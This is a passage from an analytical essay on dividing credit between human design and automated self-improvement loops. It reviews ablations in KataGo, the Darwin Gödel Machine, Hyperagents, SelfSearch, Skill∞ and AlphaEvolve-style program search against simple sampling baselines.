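| Global pooling | Gives local pattern detectors information about the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific features | Describe, for example, how close stones are to capture; includes two small rules about passing | 1,168 | 1.55 |
| Varied search length | Searches some moves thoroughly and the rest quickly | 1,242 | 1.37 |
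| Predicting the reply | The network also predicts the opponent's next move | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Forced exploration | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then leaves the bad ones out of the training targets | 1,276 | 1.25 |

The Go-specific features are the clearest case of human knowledge of the game, so they make a good worked example. Let C(s) be the computing needed to reach strength s. The multiplier for a removed input is

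C(s) without the input ÷ C(s) with the input

The run without the features reached 1,168 Elo after the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations by a standard-sized network. The complete program reached the same rating after about 2.5 ÷ 1.55 = 1.6 billion. At a steady speed, the first run needs 48 hours to reach that rating and the second needs 31. Designers can therefore leave out the features and use 55% more computing instead.

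That figure is more useful than the drop of 161 Elo points because it measures a human idea and additional self-play in the same unit. It also fits what happens in training, because a program without the features has to discover what they describe. One feature marks ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in its training than other basic ideas.

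The multipliers for the two Go-specific rows, the features and the ownership and score targets, have a product of about 2.6. The product for the four general techniques is about 3.6. All six together give 9.1, well short of the 50-fold saving. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the two-day runs stopped. He attributes some of the remaining difference to implementation and infrastructure.

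Multiplying the six figures also assumes that the techniques do not interact, and Wu's runs did not test this because each removed only one. The 2014 experiment on predicting human moves included a run without any of its five techniques. The losses from removing each technique separately add up to 3.6 percentage points, and the loss from removing all five together was 3.3, so there was little interaction in that case. The interaction may be larger in self-play, where a small advantage also improves the data for the next round of training.

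All six techniques, including the general ones, came from the designers, and every run used the self-play loop. KataGo's ablations therefore divide the credit among human ideas but do not measure the loop's share.

### Where removal misleads

Designers can remove knowledge from one part of a system and reintroduce it through another. MuZero's designers removed the rule for ending a chess game from its search, but they lengthened the network's input history from 8 positions to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. That length matches the chess rule that declares a draw after fifty moves by each side without progress, so the designers' knowledge of draws entered through the size of the input. Similarly, AlphaZero's designers did not tune its search for each game, but they took most of its settings from AlphaGo Zero, whose designers had optimised them for Go.

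The rest of the system may also depend on settings that people chose while the input was present. When Wu replaced KataGo's varied search length with a fixed, long search, the program produced fewer games and began to overfit, or memorise its training data. To reduce the overfitting, Wu doubled the range of recent games the program trained on. Without that adjustment, varied search length would have looked more valuable than it is. Most of the other ablations kept the complete program's settings, so retuning might reduce their multipliers too.

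The measured value of human knowledge can depend on when the experiment stops. In the AlphaGo Zero comparison, the network trained on human games was ahead for the first hours and behind after a day. A researcher with only enough compute for those first hours would have concluded that human games were better than self-play. A compute multiplier has a similar weakness because it can change with the level of strength at which it is measured. If the program can never reach that level without human knowledge, the multiplier is infinite.

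Researchers can replace some inputs, such as a coding agent's base model, but cannot remove them. Without a rule for deciding who won, AlphaGo Zero has no results to learn from and cannot train.

### Language models trained from "zero data"

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A model invents small programming problems and learns by solving them, with no problems or answers from people in this stage of training. Depending on the type of problem, the model predicts a program's output from its input, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program from examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the results.

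People still supply the three types of problem, the interpreter and the tests for accepting a problem. A program must run, avoid unsafe operations and give the same output every time. By far the largest remaining input is the base model, which also generates the first set of problems. It has already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, so "zero data" describes only the training that comes afterwards.

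Removing the base model would very probably end the run, because a language model with random weights would almost never write a working program, and the interpreter would have nothing to check. AlphaGo Zero could start with random weights because even a game of random moves ends with a winner.

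## Freezing the improver in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

KataGo's ablations could not show how much the self-play loop contributed, because the loop ran in all of them. Researchers can measure part of a loop's contribution when agents rewrite their own code. In a fixed-improver ablation, the loop still proposes, tests and keeps changes, but the original improver makes every change, so the loop cannot improve how it makes them. The drop in score measures the value of letting the improver change, but not the value of the whole loop, because the fixed-improver version is still a self-improvement loop.

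The main experiments come from the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, Hyperagents, where freezing the improver removed between a third and all of the gain. Two later systems with stronger base models lost only a few points when their improvers were frozen, partly because they had much less to gain.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine picks and tests changes

In each turn, the Darwin Gödel Machine draws a parent at random from its archive of earlier agents, giving each agent the weight

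w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scorers. It is 0.50 for an agent that solves half the tasks and 0.05 for one that solves a fifth. The second factor shrinks as n grows, which spreads the attempts across more agents. If the better agent has ten such children and the weaker one has none, the program is slightly less likely to pick the better agent.

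Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the official tests for that task. It proposes one improvement, written like a bug report, and the parent implements it in its own code. Zhang and colleagues wrote o1's instructions, which explain how the agent's code is organised and call for improvements that would help with any project. Part of the improver is fixed even in the complete Darwin Gödel Machine, because the agent cannot change these instructions, the archive or the formula for picking parents.

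Every new agent first attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to another 140. The SWE-bench run of 80 turns took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. During the run, the agent gave itself a tool for viewing a range of lines and another for replacing a single piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, as the starting agent had to. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

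### What the ablations removed

In the fixed-improver run, the starting agent carried out every proposal, no matter which agent was the parent. In the run without an archive, each new agent that could still edit code replaced the one before it. Zhang and colleagues also tried a "greedy" version, which kept the archive but always picked the highest scorer as the parent. They ran all of these on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

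| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Freezing the improver reduced the gain by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) argues that a fixed improver can't account for the whole gain, because the frozen version would then be competitive, and it is not. That is right, but the frozen version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so a fixed improver accounts for more than half of the gain on both benchmarks.

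Removing the archive reduced the gains far more, by 27 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and by the entire gain on Polyglot. This is the largest loss in the experiment, and it comes from removing something the designers built. However, this ablation also removes selection by score. The run always continues from the newest working agent, whatever its score, so one bad change can hold back every later agent. The greedy version restores selection by score and reaches 39.7%. The 27 points therefore come from two choices the designers made, about 17 from building on the best agent so far and about 10 from also branching off weaker ones.

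The losses from freezing the improver and from removing the archive add up to 38 points, more than the total gain of 30, so dividing the gain between them would require a rule such as the Shapley value.

Part of the improver's contribution may be reliability. In the complete run, 51.3% of the new agents (about 41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) in each of the two ablations. An agent that can replace one line is presumably less likely to break its own code than one that has to rewrite the whole file. The ideas for changes came from o1 and its fixed instructions, so the ablation is weak evidence about whether the agents got better at choosing what to change. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) also notes that gains and ablations measured at the end of a run do not show whether any single edit addresses the failure that prompted it. One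 way to find out would be to give o1 the log of a randomly chosen task.

The versions ran for the same number of turns, but each ablated run cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the complete one. With the difference, the researchers could have run the fixed-improver version a second time and kept the better result. Running it longer would probably not have closed the gap, because its gains levelled off early.

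Chance is a smaller worry. Zhang and colleagues ran the complete system three times on Polyglot and got a mean score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the ablated versions vary about as much, a 10-point gap is roughly three times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because luck usually inflates the best of 80 noisy scores. The complete system gained 16.5 points, not 24, on the full Polyglot benchmark.

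### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at its programming tasks may also get better at rewriting itself. Getting better at judging research papers, however, doesn't make an agent a better programmer.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) puts a task agent and an improver into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the improver can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The improver's initial instruction is just to modify any part of the code. The improver can change prompts, tools, memory and the number of model calls. The evaluator, the task data, the base model, the number of turns and the rule for picking parents stay fixed.

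The researchers tested the system on two tasks outside ordinary programming. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, a short program that scores a simulated four-legged robot as the robot learns to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and their final test was to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible.

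Each version ran five times for 100 turns. The table gives the median test score, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets. With only five runs, the interval for the median spans the full range from the worst run to the best.

| | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
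| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Existing solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

On the robot reward task, freezing the improver removed 0.159 of the 0.312 gain (51%), and dropping the archive removed 82% of it. On paper review, either change reduced the median gain to zero.

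The zeros on paper review occur because the starting agent passes on whatever the model writes, and the model does not write its answer in the required format, so every answer counts as wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure and say that part of the early improvement is learning the interface.

That part is probably large. One version of the agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent with no judgement can score about 0.5 by answering with a single valid word. Hyperagents reached 0.710, of which about 0.5 required just the right format and only about 0.2 required better judgement. The best agent's history fits this, since one of its early edits required the answer to be exactly "accept" or "reject".

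The ablation has the same problem, because the fixed improver's typical run never got the format right in 100 turns. Its score of 0.0 therefore doesn't measure how well it could have improved the reviewing. If the designers had supplied a working format, the frozen version would have started near 0.5, and freezing the improver could have lowered the score by at most about 0.2. The robot reward task is a somewhat better test because the starting agent occasionally succeeded, although many of its reward functions failed to run.

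### A direct measure of human engineering

The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed on both tasks because its fixed instructions are about programming. They refer to bug reports, code patches and official tests, none of which exist in paper review. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions by hand and ran the system again.

The original and customised versions use the same loop and differ mainly in about a page of text that people wrote. The gap between their scores, 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards, therefore measures the value of that human work in the same unit as the loop's gains. Papers usually report only the system that the designers had already adapted to the task, so few include such a comparison.

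The page mainly tells the model that there is now a task agent to improve as well as a coding agent. Apart from a slot for a description of the task, it contains no advice about judging papers or moving robots. The page took little effort to write, but the median run achieved nothing without it.

Hyperagents scored higher than the customised version on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that an editable improver can replace this human engineering, but doesn't show that it does better. The editable improver gets credit for nearly the whole gain if nobody would have rewritten the instructions. If somebody would have, it gets 0.12 on paper review and 0.024 on robot rewards, and the true values could be zero.

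Despite the small difference in scores on robot rewards, the robots behaved differently. A robot scores 0.348 by standing as tall as it can, which is also what it does when the reward is simply its height. The customised version often got stuck at that score, while Hyperagents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump.

In programming, where the original instructions fit the task, making the improver editable brought no clear benefit. Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% to 30.7% for the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine.

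The researchers also tested the rule for picking parents, another piece of designer input. The starting agent averaged 0.030 across the two tasks. The system reached 0.428 with parents picked at random and 0.532 with the hand-designed rule. In a third version, the system started with random picking and could rewrite the rule itself. It reached 0.491, about 60% of the way from random picking to the designers' rule. In every run, this version came up with variants of a textbook formula called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus for options the search has rarely tried. With five runs per version, these differences are not significant either.

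### Testing the improver by itself

In a normal run, the task agent and the improver change together, so a high final score doesn't show that the improver got better. Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k, to test the improver alone. They freeze an improver, give it a starting task agent, and let it produce k new agents. Then

imp@k = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent

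Validation tasks determine which new agent is best, and separate test tasks supply the scores. Because the improver cannot change during the fixed-improver ablation, the ablation can be used to measure improvers, with differences in imp@k reflecting how good each one was at the start.

The researchers applied the measure to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agent gives each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of grades that match an expert's. None of the agents had practised on this task. The researchers took one agent from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots, choosing agents whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations, and gave each agent's improver 50 attempts.

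The original improver and the improvers from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine both had a median imp@50 of 0.0, so whatever the Darwin Gödel Machine runs had learned did not carry over. Improvers from Hyperagents had a median of 0.630.

The transferred agents also included their old task agents, which could have been the real source of the gain. To check, the researchers undid all the changes to one part of each transferred agent and kept those to the other.

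| What they transferred | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The improver accounts for almost all of the benefit. The last two rows have the same mean, 0.606, so adding the old task agent to the transferred improver made no difference on average. This comparison is much better evidence than a final score would be that a loop has produced a better improver. Judging by their code, the transferred improvers may have done better because they kept records of which changes had helped and stored notes for later turns, without being told to do either.

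Some of the 0.630 comes from learning the format, since the starting agent scored 0.0 for the same reason as in paper review. Choosing among the four grades at random would score about 0.25.

The advantage also shrinks with time. When the researchers let the improver keep changing and ran the system for 200 turns, it reached 0.640 starting from the transferred agents and 0.610 starting from the original one, a difference that was not significant. A transferred improver seems to save time more than it raises the final score. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a claim of recursive gains requires evidence that successive inherited revisions make later adaptation better. The transfer test compares an original improver with an evolved one, so it shows that the improver got better over the run as a whole, but not that each generation was better at improving the next.

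### Smaller effects in SelfSearch and Skill∞

Two systems from late 2026 lost much less when researchers froze the improver. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) started from an adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent. While changing itself, the agent reads records of its earlier editing sessions and fixes the difficulties it finds there, such as a search tool that returned too much text. It never sees benchmark tasks or scores during this process. Each search produced two lines of agents over ten generations, one instructed to add capabilities and the other to adapt better when a plan fails.

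In the ablation, the starting agent made every edit but could still read the records. The table shows the average success of the two final agents on 120 SWE-bench tasks.

| | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Fixed improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| No records of earlier sessions | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Complete system | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Freezing the improver lowered scores by 1.7 percentage points with the GPT models and 2.9 with the DeepSeek models. Each pair of agents made 240 attempts, so these losses amount to 4 and 7 solved tasks. Each version had one search per model family, and one of the two GPT agents did slightly better with the fixed improver. The results are compatible with either a small benefit from a changing improver or no benefit.

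The designers did some work that the ablation doesn't vary, because it went into both the complete and the frozen versions. During pilot runs, Yang and colleagues read what the improver did and used it to refine the goals and guidance in the search prompts. They also gave the DeepSeek models a page of design advice that the GPT models did not get.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) improves skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them for a task. The procedure for improving skills is itself a skill. The agent first uses this procedure to rewrite the procedure itself, testing each version on a few practice problems. It then follows the refined procedure to write skills for 83 tasks in areas such as software, finance and media.

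Without any skill, the agent solved 45.5% of the tasks. Skills written with the researchers' original procedure, the seed, raised this to 55.9%, and skills written with the refined procedure raised it to 60.7%. The seed alone therefore gave 10.4 points of the 15.2-point gain, and refining it added 4.8. For comparison, skills written by people reached 56.4%.

The refined procedure raised scores by 24.0 points in mathematics and 22.2 in media, but lowered them by 5.4 in industrial tasks and by 2.9 each in cybersecurity and natural science. Mathematics and media make up 14 of the 83 tasks but account for about four-fifths of the net gain. Tao and colleagues attribute the largest gains to a stricter rule that the agent wrote into the procedure, under which a fix counts as confirmed only if the next attempt makes progress on the failure the fix was meant to address.

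Refining the procedure used about as many tokens as writing eleven skills, which adds less than 15% to the tokens used for each of the 83. The seed version could have used those extra tokens to try more candidates. A larger search helped on the subset of tasks where the researchers tested it, so a comparison with equal compute might show a gain slightly below 4.8 points.

### Why the effects differ

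Freezing the improver lowered scores by 1.7 to 71 points. These reductions look more alike as shares of each system's total gain. The table multiplies the Hyperagents scores by 100.

| System and test | Start | Fixed improver | Complete system | Points lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 37% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 42% |
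| Hyperagents, paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 100% |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 6.0 | 21.3 | 37.2 | 15.9 | 51% |
| SelfSearch, GPT-5.6 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 1.7 | over 100% |
| SelfSearch, DeepSeek V4 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 2.9 | 58% |
| Skill∞ | 45.5 | 55.9 | 60.7 | 4.8 | 32% |

The share is between about a third and three-fifths, excluding paper review, where the format distorts the result, and SelfSearch with GPT-5.6, where there was hardly any gain to divide. The systems and tests are too different to treat this range as a general law, but it suggests that the effects in SelfSearch and Skill∞ are small mostly because the total gains were small.

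The starting agent largely determines the total gain, and designers choose the starting agent. In Hyperagents' work on mathematics grading, the system gained 0.61 in 200 turns when it started from an agent that could not produce a valid grade. The researchers also started it from ProofAutoGrader, a published grader that people had written, together with an improver from the earlier runs. Accuracy on the full benchmark then rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. A programmer could have done much of the work behind the 0.61 gain beforehand.

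Designers can also leave already common tools out of the starting agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine had to invent a tool for replacing a single piece of text, whereas Hyperagents' first agent came with that ability, so the loop gets credit for the tool in the first experiment and the designers get it in the second. SelfSearch's agents started with the old whole-file editor and reinvented both text replacement and line-range viewing within three generations, but this time the tools made little difference to the score.

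That is probably because the base models had improved so much. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a selection of the same tasks, SelfSearch's adaptation of that simple design solved 75.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 81.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. This gain of 55 to 62 points is about twice what the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop had added in 80 turns, and most of the credit for it presumably belongs to the people who trained the newer models.

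A stronger model can leave more for the loop to do. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the Darwin Gödel Machine's first and best SWE-bench agents, the scores were 19.0% and 59.5%, a larger difference than with the original model. The simple scaffold seems to have held the newer model back. On Polyglot, by contrast, the agent that the loop had developed with o3-mini raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3%. The loop's contribution apparently depends on the gap between what a model can do and what the starting scaffold lets it do. The formatting failure in paper review is an extreme case of such a gap.

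The base model also has to be good enough to make useful changes. *Dalek* (2026) cites a result from an earlier system, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in which an improver rewrites its own code. Its average performance rose from one iteration to the next with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

A high starting score doesn't rule out a large gain either. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that started at 50.8% on 60 Polyglot tasks and reached 93.2%. Its ablations left the improver unchanged and removed two human-designed parts of the search method. With the same budget of 200 evaluations, the system reached 79.7% without one part and 74.6% without the other. SelfSearch might also have shown a larger effect on a different benchmark, because Yang and colleagues ran their fixed-improver ablation only on SWE-bench Verified, where their agents had the least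 room to improve. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, one of their agents gained 11.2 points.

Hyperagents ran each version five times, which is enough to show that freezing the improver hurt performance. On robot rewards, the worst run of the complete system scored 0.355 and the best run with a frozen improver scored 0.348. The gap on paper review was much wider. If the two versions were equally good, every run of one would beat every run of the other in only about one in 126 experiments. Five runs are too few to tell Hyperagents apart from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine. SelfSearch ran only one search per model family, so an effect of two or three points could be luck.

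## Testing AlphaEvolve-style search against random sampling

Comparing a loop with a compute-matched baseline, such as the best of many independent attempts, can help show whether the loop was worth running at all, which freezing the improver can't. In tests on program search, where a language model keeps rewriting promising programs, simple sampling did about as well as an elaborate loop. What people built into the problem beforehand often mattered more than the search method.

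### How AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve search

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves programs and uses a language model to produce the mutations. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each program. The user can also add background such as equations or research papers. The system then repeats four steps:

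1. It draws a parent and a few other programs from a database of earlier ones, favouring high scorers but keeping some variety.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a Gemini model to change the parent.
3. It runs the new program and scores it.
4. It adds the new program to the database.

In most of the mathematical work, the evolving programs are search procedures. Each one has a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly tries millions of candidates.

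On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by an average of 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so in that application it is a self-improvement loop. The mathematical searches don't improve the system itself, but they take far fewer resources to repeat, and most comparisons with simpler methods use them.

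AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but Sakana AI released an open-source alternative, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe in *ShinkaEvolve*. It picks parent programs with a formula much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It also filters out near-copies of existing programs, and it learns which of several language models produces the largest improvements and calls that model more often. One test was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result after trying only 150 programs.

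### How the best score rises without learning

The best score in a search rises with the number of attempts even if the system learns nothing from them. Let F(x) be the chance that a single attempt scores x or less. The chance that all n independent attempts score x or less is F(x)ⁿ. If scores cannot be negative, the expected best score is

E[best of n] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(x)ⁿ) dx

Suppose a model writes programs that score 50 with probability 90%, 60 with probability 9% and 70 with probability 1%. The integral then becomes 50 + 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 10(1 − 0.99ⁿ).

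| Independent attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1 |
| 10 | 57.5 |
| 100 | 66.3 |
| 1,000 | 70.0 |

A loop that climbed from 51 to 66 over 100 programs would look impressive, but random sampling would have done as well. Only the improvement beyond 66.3, the score sampling reaches, can be credited to building on earlier programs. However, sampling can never exceed 70 in this example, so no number of independent attempts would match a loop that reached 80 by combining ideas from several programs.

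### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two baselines. Independent sampling is best-of-n with the same prompt for every attempt. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, then repeatedly generates 20 more, each time showing the model three random programs from the previous generation that ran successfully, along with their scores. It starts over after ten generations.

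Sequential sampling builds on earlier programs without selecting the better ones. Comparing ShinkaEvolve with it therefore tests the value of selecting by score and of ShinkaEvolve's other components, while a comparison with independent sampling tests the value of building on earlier programs at all.

The researchers took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 of model calls per problem. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained very little mathematical advice. The table includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

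| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
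| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Against ShinkaEvolve on the nine problems, sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three, while independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five. Building on earlier programs may therefore help a little, but there is no sign that ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate machinery does. In a separate test on ten programming contests, where each method could write 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

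The clearest exception to the good results for sampling is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, while both sampling baselines reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues had expected iterative methods to do better here, because models tend to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. But sequential sampling did no better than independent sampling, and ShinkaEvolve did worst. The gap of 155 spheres shows that $20 of sampling could not replace whatever AlphaEvolve's developers had given it, but it doesn't measure the value of evolution, because AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

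Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, so the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each. For the baselines, they generated more programs than $20 would buy and resampled them to estimate how often each baseline would match ShinkaEvolve (for independent sampling, this is the pass@k calculation). Resampling accounts for luck in the baselines' results but not in ShinkaEvolve's. For example, ShinkaEvolve's narrow win on circle packing may have been lucky, since it reached that result in only one of three runs in a separate test with the same short prompt.

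### Expert hints

A separate test measured the value of hints. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, advice to vary the circle sizes and place some circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a suitable optimisation package. ShinkaEvolve reached the known bound in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with the short prompt and all other settings unchanged. This threefold difference in success rate corresponds to about 1.6 bits of information.

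Six runs is a small sample. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs happened to succeed, all three runs with hints would be among the successes one time in five. But mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve on a larger scale came to a similar conclusion.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They report that it always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the results significantly. These are impressions from experience, but the paper also includes a direct comparison, on the problem of finding small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a two-dimensional grid of q²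 points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, which is far more when q is large, but not how to do it. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached the size they had mentioned.

Hints can make a loop look more efficient than it is. Lange and colleagues reached their circle-packing result with 150 programs in a run that used expert hints, so some of the credit for that speed belongs to the people who wrote the prompt.

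The value of a hint also depends on the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to the baselines, scores fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. They suspect that the prompt was written to prevent the mistakes ShinkaEvolve makes. In an earlier version of the experiment, a different kind of help, a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres, let independent sampling match ShinkaEvolve's best packing. A test with one search method therefore can't show how much the same hints would help another.

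### A better formulation

The uncertainty inequality provides the clearest comparison between search and human input. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each of the two stays non-negative beyond some distance from zero, and the problem is to make the product of these two distances as small as possible.

Mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523 by combining a few Hermite functions with three adjustable coefficients. AlphaEvolve kept this formulation and searched for better coefficients, which lowered the bound to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same value.

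Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by allowing seven adjustable coefficients instead of three and rescaling the functions so that the computer could handle the additional ones accurately. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. Searching the old formulation had improved the result by 0.0002, and the new formulation added 0.0039, about 20 times as much.

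These figures fit the same kind of table as the invented example of hints and a loop. The researchers did not measure the new formulation's value without a search, but it must be at least as good as 0.3523, because the larger search space still contains the mathematicians' function.

| | No new search | With a search |
|---|---|---|
| Old formulation | 0.3523 | 0.3521 |
| New formulation | 0.3523 | 0.3482 |

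The search alone improves the bound by 0.0002, and the change of formulation alone doesn't improve it. The remaining 0.0039, or 95% of the total, is an interaction between the two, since a larger search space is useful only if something searches it. The experiment therefore shows that any of the three search methods was good enough, not that search was unimportant. None of the methods could have changed the formulation, because people had fixed the search space.

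The researchers also narrowed the search space in three other problems. When they capped each circle's radius at 0.1, for instance, all three methods found the same packing, with a total of 2.514 instead of about 2.636. A tighter limit had to lower the score, but the tie again suggests that the search space determined the result.

In the original AlphaEvolve work, the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which the system made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them. Georgiev and colleagues, including both mathematicians, illustrate how much the scoring can matter with the problem of arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious one, a count of touching pairs, because it rewarded small steps towards touching.

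### Agent scaffolds and a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues also searched for scaffolds, which is closer to what the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Each candidate was a program that could call the small model GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times to answer a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve, ADAS and independent sampling, selected one scaffold from each by its score on the 2024 questions, and tested those scaffolds on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they handwrote a simple scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

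All three automated methods scored lower than the majority vote. Their accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 questions. Accuracy for the majority vote, which nobody had selected for its 2024 score, dropped by about five points, so harder questions probably explain only part of the automated methods' decline.

Luck in selecting the best scaffold can explain much of the rest. Each scaffold answered 30 questions three times. According to Gideoni and colleagues, reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's measured accuracy to half a point would take about 60 repetitions, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three repetitions. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest measured score would be about five points above their true accuracy. Here too, testing more scaffolds would raise the highest score without any scaffold being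 better.

When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times, the difference between methods disappeared: ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling 49% of the time. They then chose again from the independently sampled scaffolds, this time re-testing the most promising ones more thoroughly first. The new choice was about as good as the ten-vote majority. A better evaluation procedure, which people designed, helped more than a better search method.

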